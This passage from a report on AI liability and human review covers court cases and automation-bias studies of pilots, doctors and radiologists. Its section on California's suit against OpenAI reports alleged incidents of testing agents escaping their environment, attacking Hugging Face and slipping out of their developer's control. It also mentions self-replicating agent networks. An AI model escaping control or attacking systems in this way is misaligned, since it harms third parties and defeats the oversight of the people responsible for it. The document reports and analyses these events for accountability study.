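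The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because there was an obvious risk that a chatbot would mislead customers about fares, and the airline hadn't shown what it did to prevent this. The tribunal didn't need to find out how the chatbot arrived at its answer or whether anyone at Air Canada had imagined that answer. The ruling binds no other court and the sum was small, but its reasoning would carry over easily to other organisations that use a chatbot to deal with the public.

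### A fatal crash on Autopilot

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver who was supposed to be supervising its Autopilot system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot can steer and brake, but the driver must pay constant attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

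McGee had been careless. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he had pressed the accelerator to go well over the 45 mph limit and had used Autopilot on a road it wasn't meant for. But the judge let the jury consider two possible design defects: Tesla allowed drivers to turn on Autopilot in places it couldn't handle, and the company arguably did too little to make sure they were watching the road. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car turned Autopilot off, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, including once on the trip that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

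In August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash* reports a total award of $329 million. About $129 million of that was compensation, of which Tesla owed a third, roughly $43 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which punish conduct rather than repay a loss, and the jury imposed these on Tesla alone.

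Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court and was still contesting the award in July. Electrek reports that the company has settled at least four other Autopilot suits since the verdict.

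Tesla's own cars were recording drivers' inattention, so the verdict against the company is poor evidence that companies must pay for harm they couldn't foresee. Prosecutors charged the human operator after the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, but the Tesla verdict is better evidence that a civil jury can find both that the person at the wheel failed badly and that the company should have expected such failures.

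### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The attack surprised the agents' creators, according to Farrar (2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

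No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the complaint. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports the state's claims that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while training and testing its models, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping their test environment.

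Both descriptions of the attack could be true. OpenAI's staff may have been astonished that agents attacked this company in this way, but still have had good reason to expect that some agent would escape and do damage. If the state can prove the earlier escapes, it won't need to show that anyone predicted the target.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Being singled out may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because a lab can plan for a danger that every major lab has identified.

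The case may not settle much about negligence, because California is suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. It seeks court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A suit Florida filed against OpenAI in June over ChatGPT could test the ordinary rules more directly. Its claims include both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

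### Agents with no clear owner

In all these cases the victim or the state knew whom to sue. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard are working on what should happen when no one knows whom to sue. Their "canine agentic framework", described in Farrar's October 2026 article, borrows from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for them.

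| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | *Pomeranian*: New York City's chatbot, which told business owners they could take a cut of workers' tips | *Fox*: an openly available model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| **Higher risk** | *Pit bull*: a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients | *Wolf*: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

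Existing law can deal with low-risk AI agents, and with more dangerous ones if regulators watch them more closely. It has difficulty with agents that nobody can trace to a responsible person. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock explains that the person who makes an agent is normally responsible for what it does, even if it creates another agent. He expects this to break down once thousands of layers of agents report to one another, because nobody will be able to connect a harm with the person who created the first agent. Some agents may also keep running after everyone has forgotten them.

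He suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without identification naming its owner, and that a shop could let unknown agents browse but not buy. These are sensible precautions because they establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. He also suggests that AI systems could be "incorporated" so that people could sue them. An article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) gives a good reason to doubt this idea. It argues that for two thousand years, corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and other non-human legal persons have operated through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. If an incorporated agent had no such officeholder, a court would have no one to question.

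Treating a case as a wolf scenario can also lead people to excuse those involved too quickly. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of that scenario, but OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, and California had no trouble finding the company. The common law has long held people who keep wolves strictly liable for the damage the animals do, even after an escape.

A different problem arises when a known user and a known developer both contributed to what an agent did. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) notes that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Yao separates cases where the agent goes off course by itself, where someone uses it purely as a tool, and where the user and the agent plan together. Ordinary product law can handle the tool cases. For joint planning, Yao looks to the rules for people who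 act in concert. This approach would push courts to examine what the user and the system did together, which they could do only if someone had kept a record.

### Records that nobody kept

Often nobody has such a record. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that EU law is making it clearer which organisation has the legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to explain what happened. A lender's systems may log what went into an AI service and what came out, but not which version of the model was running, what instructions and documents it received, or which thresholds applied. Suppliers hold some of this information, and they may have updated the model since. Omar's pharmacy chain could have a legal duty to give him an explanation that only the developer can provide.

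The disclosure rules and presumptions in the Product Liability Directive partly address this problem. A developer that hides its records risks a presumption against it, so it has a strong reason to produce them. But a court can't order anyone to hand over a log that never existed. Omar would then need the rule for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, and would still have to show that a defect was likely. Better records would help more, and deployers can demand them in their contracts before anyone gets hurt. Even a state with subpoena powers can have trouble getting records. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

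### Payment without a wrongdoer

Some critics would say that these rules don't settle who is morally to blame. When a developer compensates Omar under strict liability, the payment doesn't establish who, if anyone, did wrong. Settlements add to the problem because a company can pay to end a case before a jury decides who was at fault.

Defenders of strict liability can accept this, because the rule is meant to decide who bears a loss. Omar didn't choose the software, couldn't inspect it and earned nothing from it, so it is fairer for the cost to fall on the company that did all three, whether or not the company deserves blame. A lawsuit can also do more than compensate the victim. The Tesla case put 23 ignored lockouts on the public record and led a jury to divide responsibility in percentages. But that happened because the victims went to trial and alleged misconduct. Strict liability by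 itself gives a victim compensation and perhaps some documents.

### The cost to useful systems

The other worry is that companies will stop selling products that do more good than harm. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the Tesla verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive awards discourage innovation that benefits society, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. They object mainly to the punitive damages, and a court could accept that objection without changing the $43 million in compensation.

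Strict liability can discourage a useful product even without punitive damages. Suppose pharmacists working alone injure 100 patients a year with wrong doses, and are negligent in 10 of those cases. If each injury costs $50,000, the total is $5 million, but the pharmacies owe only $500,000. Now suppose Omar's software reduces the number of injuries to 20, all caused by defects. Patients are much better off, but the developer owes $1 million. The software saves the pharmacies only $500,000 in damages, so unless it also saves them time or brings in customers, they won't pay the developer enough to cover the $1 million.

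The distortion in this example comes from fully compensating patients injured by blameless software but giving nothing to those injured by a blameless pharmacist. A legislature could remove it by compensating both groups, perhaps through insurance, or by capping what developers owe. Freeing developers from all liability would also remove it, but then the 20 injured patients would bear the losses from an improvement that benefits everyone else, and the developer would have less reason to reduce their number to 10.

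## Whether human reviewers notice a machine's errors

Whether Leila was careless in approving Omar's prescription depends partly on what a careful pharmacist would have noticed. Most arguments for human review assume that careful people notice many errors. Psychologists began testing that assumption long before pharmacies had AI, first with operators of industrial plants and aircraft and more recently with doctors.

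In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people might miss a machine's errors. She wrote mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Engineers automated what they could and left the operators the rest, which in practice meant watching the computer and taking over when it failed. This was harder than running the plant by hand, and the operators no longer got the regular practice that had kept them skilled.

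Monitoring a machine is difficult because little happens. Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective visual attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Some managers try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails.

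Taking over from an automated system is difficult because skills fade. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An operator who has only watched for months may be a beginner again, and she has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

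Green also raises the problem of asking people to check a machine that makes better decisions than they do. More practice wouldn't solve this. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task", because the operator can't repeat the computer's calculations fast enough and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This description fits best where the person and the machine use the same data.

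### A simulated flight

In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how well people watch a machine, in NASA-funded research reported in *Automation*. Her group asked 80 students to fly eight short simulated flights. Each student used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took constant attention, and also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. These events occurred 100 times over the eight flights.

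Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid wasn't completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave advice that the gauges or the map contradicted.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events on which the aid was silent, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided students also followed the aid's wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six. Only one of them never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. The aided students still scored higher overall than those without the aid.

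| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 on which it was wrong | About 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid helped the students on about 11 events and hurt them on about 6, so someone who looked only at the total would recommend it, while someone who looked only at the twelve failures would remove it. The gains and losses also fall on different people. In a benefits office, the same software can catch more fraud, which benefits the public, and make caseworkers miss an honest explanation, which gets Anna suspended.

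The students added little as reviewers. Someone who followed the aid every time would have handled 88 events correctly, and the students handled 88.67. They correctly handled between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but mishandled about five of those on which it was right.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its advice by a similar amount. But the students who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. People can rely on a machine to do the monitoring even when they know it makes mistakes.

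### A second person, a warning or a prompt

Many organisations expect a second person to catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, both students were responsible for watching the gauges and the map, but only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

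Pairs did no better than people working alone on either silent failures or wrong advice. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found these errors in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. Pairs may have done no better because people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen.

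The experiment is weaker evidence against the AI Act's rule on identity matches, because that rule requires the two people to work separately. Skitka's pairs shared a screen, and one member of each pair was busy with arithmetic. Their situation was closer to that of two caseworkers looking at the same red label together.

Skitka also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the aid's advice, another that they must, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every piece of advice. Neither the prompt nor the instruction to check made a difference. Students who learned about the errors followed wrong advice less often, an average of 2.59 times in six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. This training didn't help with silent failures, perhaps because students then had no advice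 to check and no cue to look.

### Failing to look, or looking and giving way

Someone who follows a machine's wrong advice may have missed the evidence against it, or may have seen that evidence and believed the machine anyway. To separate these explanations, Skitka wrote three scenarios in which nobody could miss the contrary evidence.

In one of them, 70 students imagined flying a plane that had begun to smell of smoke. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and students generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about an overheating car and a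 nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

In the car and reactor scenarios, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing. Here the students did lean towards acting, especially when acting was safe or waiting was dangerous. This could explain part of the trouble in the flight simulation, where the aid typically recommended an action.

Skitka concluded that people follow a machine's wrong advice mainly because they don't check the other evidence, rather than because they check it and discount what they see. But the students in her study had exact percentages for the reliability of both the machine and the other evidence. The finding may not apply to caseworkers, who have no such figure for a payslip.

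In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and also explained the errors mainly by attention. People divide limited attention among their tasks, and when a machine seems to be handling one task, they turn to the others. Someone who has stopped watching a gauge will miss a failure that the machine doesn't signal, as well as a reading that contradicts the machine's advice. Omission and commission errors therefore have overlapping causes. Parasuraman and Manzey add that attention can lapse even while someone is looking at the right reading, as with Bainbridge's operators and their logs.

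On this account, workload matters because people monitor poorly when their attention is elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a machine that seems reliable, appears when other tasks compete with the monitoring. Anna's caseworker, who has a minute per claim, is in this situation. Bainbridge's operators had the opposite problem of too little to do, as does the operator of a test car on an empty road. A manager who adds or removes work to fix one problem could easily cause the other.

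Parasuraman and Manzey also found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and they concluded that training and instructions couldn't prevent automation bias. Skitka found that teaching students about the errors reduced one kind by about a third, which is compatible with that conclusion only if "prevent" means "eliminate".

### Doctors given wrong advice

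Trials with clinicians are a better guide to professional work than simulator studies with students, who have little training and nothing at stake. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

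The clinicians first treated three patients on paper without AI. They then treated six more with an AI system that scored the likelihood of each condition, and in three of these cases at least one score was misleading. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when shown the wrong scores. Because the choice was whether or not to give the treatment, random guessing would also have been right about 50% of the time.

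Another group of clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of the wrong scores. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left more conditions untreated than clinicians working without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that a missing score gave no information about the patient. Some may still have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong, as Skitka's students apparently did.

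Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the three with errors was about 28 points.

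NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which about 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT. The comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better by themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 physicians, in which cues about how far to trust each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

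### Giving up a correct answer

Neither trial shows whether the doctors had failed to examine the case or had examined it and deferred. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to distinguishing these possibilities. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer each question alone, then showed them the AI's answer and the sources it cited and let them change their own answers.

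In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which sources supported the AI, so those already doubting their own answer may have been more likely to see support for the AI's.

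As in the flight simulation, the help still improved performance on average. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Participants corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Trainee radiologists have shown a similar willingness to defer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that trainees changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the breast scan correctly.

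This suggests that Skitka's conclusion holds for some kinds of review better than others. Her gauges were always right, so anyone could find the answer by looking at them. A doctor who looks at a rash forms an opinion, and if she is unsure of it, she has some reason to defer to the machine. Anna's caseworker could have settled the matter by checking payslips, much as the students could have checked the gauges. Judging whether a parent is likely to neglect a child is more like diagnosing a rash, so getting a caseworker to open the file may not be enough to catch the machine's errors.

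### How often reviewers give way

Experience seems to help reviewers notice a machine's errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

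Other studies report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct first judgement because of faulty AI advice about 7% of the time. Participants relied on the AI more under time pressure, as Parasuraman and Manzey would predict, and more experienced participants relied on it less. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. They did worse with the AI in 0.6% of observations.

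Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 0.6% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Chanda and colleagues' 17 out of 48 is a share of only the cases in which the AI could have led a physician from a right answer to a wrong one. The lung study also shows that people can agree with a wrong AI without having been misled by it. The pathologists' diagnosis matched the AI's mistake 93 times, but in 81 of these cases they had also been wrong without it.

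Even an unbiased reviewer can miss a machine's errors. Machines often fail on difficult cases, which are difficult for people too, and a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested physicians on complex cases because the study's AI did poorly on them. Without advice, the physicians chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time.

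*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* is good evidence that reviewers don't always defer to machines, and that some are harder on machines than on colleagues. In the study, a second radiologist checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. The odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, an example of automation neglect. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

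But scepticism helps only if reviewers direct it at the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With one design of the advice, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the right advice; with another, the figures were 35.4% and 22.6%. The design changed how often people overrode the AI, but not how well they told its mistakes from its correct answers.

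The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI "has accumulated" since the previous edition in January 2025. It also notes that researchers have little access to data on real use and few long-term studies. The trials with clinicians have this weakness. Most used written cases or simulated advice, and the researchers made the advice wrong in up to half of the cases, far more often than a hospital would accept. In practice, errors would be rarer and doctors would have less reason to expect them, so a doctor who catches planted errors in a trial might still miss a real one at work.

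### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Someone could object that all these people were behaving sensibly. People don't recheck every sum a calculator does. If a machine is nearly always right and checking takes effort, the best policy may be to trust it and accept an occasional mistake. It seems unfair to call that a bias.

For some cases this is correct. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a check catches a share *c* of its errors, each error does harm worth *H*, and each check costs *k*. Ignoring any right decisions that the reviewer spoils, a check is worth making only if

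*e* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

Suppose 2% of the flags in Anna's office are wrong, a check catches half of the wrong ones, and a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm. The average check then prevents $20 of harm, so it is worth making if it costs $10. If only 0.5% of the flags are wrong, the average check prevents $5 of harm, and the office could spend the $10 better elsewhere.

Skitka's figures also give the objection some support. The aid in the study handled 88% of events correctly. If the students had behaved the same way however reliable the aid was, it would have raised their total score at any accuracy above about 80%.

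However, the students could have used the aid without trusting it, by waiting for its prompt and then glancing at the gauge, which was on the same screen and always right. They may have been saving their attention for steering, but they steered no better than the students who had no aid.

The caseworker's incentives also differ from the office's. Checking a flag takes her several minutes and puts her behind on her target, while Anna bears the $2,000 of harm. Unless someone holds the caseworker accountable for that harm, approving every flag can be rational for her even when a check would benefit the office or the public.

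Where trusting the machine is the best policy, the objection is a reason not to rely on human review. It might excuse Leila for approving the dose, but her review would still have failed to stop Omar from taking it. An employer can't count the time saved by trusting the software as time spent checking it. If caseworkers can meet their targets only by assuming that the flags are right, the office has no grounds for presenting the caseworkers' review as a safeguard.

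### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who sensibly relies on a machine also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to check. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in a 2025 study of colonoscopies in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centres in Poland had begun using AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during some examinations. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those from the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

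A fall of six percentage points is large, particularly among experienced doctors, but this wasn't a randomised trial. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to the machine marking each polyp and searched less hard when it was off. Such a lapse in attention would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

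The study measured how well doctors work without the AI rather than how well they catch its mistakes. But a doctor who finds fewer polyps alone will presumably also find fewer of those the AI misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the concern that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, though it considers such wider effects "highly speculative" for now.

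Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, giving them regular practice on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. At Omar's pharmacy, the equivalent would be for pharmacists to work out some doses without the software every week, for as long as the chain used it.

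## Whether human review makes decisions better

Reviewers who miss many of a machine's errors still catch some, but they also change some of its right answers to wrong ones. Whether review improves decisions overall depends largely on how accurate the machine is and what information the reviewer has that the machine lacks.

### The break-even point

With *e* again as the machine's error rate, *c* as the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects and *f* as the share of its right answers that she spoils, review raises accuracy only if

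*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In every 1,000 cases she fixes 40 errors and adds 45, so accuracy falls by half a percentage point. The students in Skitka's flight simulation fixed about as many errors as they added.

The same reviewer does more damage when the machine is more accurate. Suppose the developer improves the machine until it is wrong in only 2% of cases, or 20 in 1,000. The reviewer still corrects 40% of the errors, but that is now only 8 cases, so to reduce the total she has to spoil fewer than about 0.8% of the right answers. If she keeps spoiling 5%, she adds 49 errors, and the total rises from 20 to 61.

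| Machine's error rate | Errors she corrects in 1,000 cases | Right answers she can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 120 of 700 (17%) |
| 10% | 40 | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| 2% | 8 | 8 of 980 (0.8%) |
| 0.5% | 2 | 2 of 995 (0.2%) |

Correcting an error is also harder than noticing it when there are more than two options. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, while a caseworker who rejects a wrong fraud flag is left with the right decision.

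The condition changes if some errors matter more than others. If correcting an error is worth *G* and spoiling a right answer costs *L*, review does more good than harm only if

*c* × *e* × *G* > *f* × (1 − *e*) × *L*,

and the difference also has to cover the reviewer's wages. Suppose 2% of the flags in Anna's office are wrong, and a caseworker clears 40% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones. For every 1,000 flags, she rescues 8 honest claimants and lets about 20 fraudsters go. If a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm and a missed fraud costs $500, she prevents $16,000 of harm and causes about $10,000. Her review is worthwhile although it makes the office less accurate. An office that relies on this argument should settle the two figures in advance, because it could justify almost any reviewer by choosing them afterwards.

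### Why people change right answers

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes how people who work with accurate AI make decisions worse by trying to improve them (in German, *verschlimmbessern*). It suggests several reasons for this. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and merely approving the machine's answer feels wrong. They also underestimate the machine's accuracy, even after seeing the statistics, and are more ready to dismiss advice if they think it comes from a machine.

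*Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, describes an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova that tested what people do when they can adjust a recommendation. They asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Switzerland, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test, based on short personal profiles. Students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the researchers told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

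The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, and when they did adjust one with a large error, they tended to change it less. This is worse than adjusting at random, which would change large errors as often as small ones.

The students had little chance of doing better, because a short profile seldom shows that an estimate is far off. Sele and Chugunova say the result may depend on the reviewer's expertise and information. They also found that students were more likely to choose the model over the equally accurate person when they could adjust the estimates. The share choosing the model rose by 7 percentage points, from 66%. If staff would otherwise ignore a good model, letting them alter its answers could be worthwhile even if some of their changes make the answers worse.

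### People and AI, separately and together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

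On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One group of researchers found both patterns using the same design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

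| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI was wrong 27% of the time, and people raised its accuracy by 17 points. So they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel task, people alone did little better than guessing, and their changes lowered the AI's accuracy by four points. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

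The relevant comparison depends on what an organisation does now. The 0.64 applies to a hospital whose doctors work without AI, where adding AI will probably help. The −0.54 applies to a benefits office that already has accurate software and is deciding whether to add reviewers. People who want a reviewer in every system often cite evidence that AI improves human decisions, but that evidence doesn't show that adding a reviewer improves an AI system's decisions.

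Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or its confidence level, two popular remedies, made no significant difference on average. The type of task did matter. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone at choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which is what most reviewers do. They did better on average at creating something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but there were too few results to rule out chance.

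These averages combine experiments with very different results, and much of the variation remains unexplained. Participants ranged from doctors to online workers. The experiments used tasks that people and AI could each do alone, so the analysis leaves out work that needs both. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI combinations. Only three experiments assigned each partner, in advance, the parts of the work it did better. The gain in those experiments was small and could easily have been due to chance.

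### Reviewers who find out whether they were right

Most participants in these experiments also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported them. In the typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

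When people got feedback, human-AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without feedback they tended to do worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out how often answers with that kind of explanation turn out to be wrong.

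None of the experiments had deliberately given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could have another cause, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Their idea still matters in practice because many reviewers never get useful feedback. When Anna's caseworker clears a flag, nobody tells her whether the claimant had committed fraud. When she approves one, she might hear about a successful appeal months later, if at all. Spending an afternoon reviewing old cases and being told the answers could teach her more about her own judgement than ten years of reviewing claims this way.

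### Radiologists with an accurate assistant

The experiments with online workers do not show how well experts would do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which was available to the AI. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

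Seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and most could have improved by copying it. A perfect combination of their opinions and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it, but the benefits and harms cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also improved the estimates of radiologists who were unsure, and worsened the estimates of those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was wrong.

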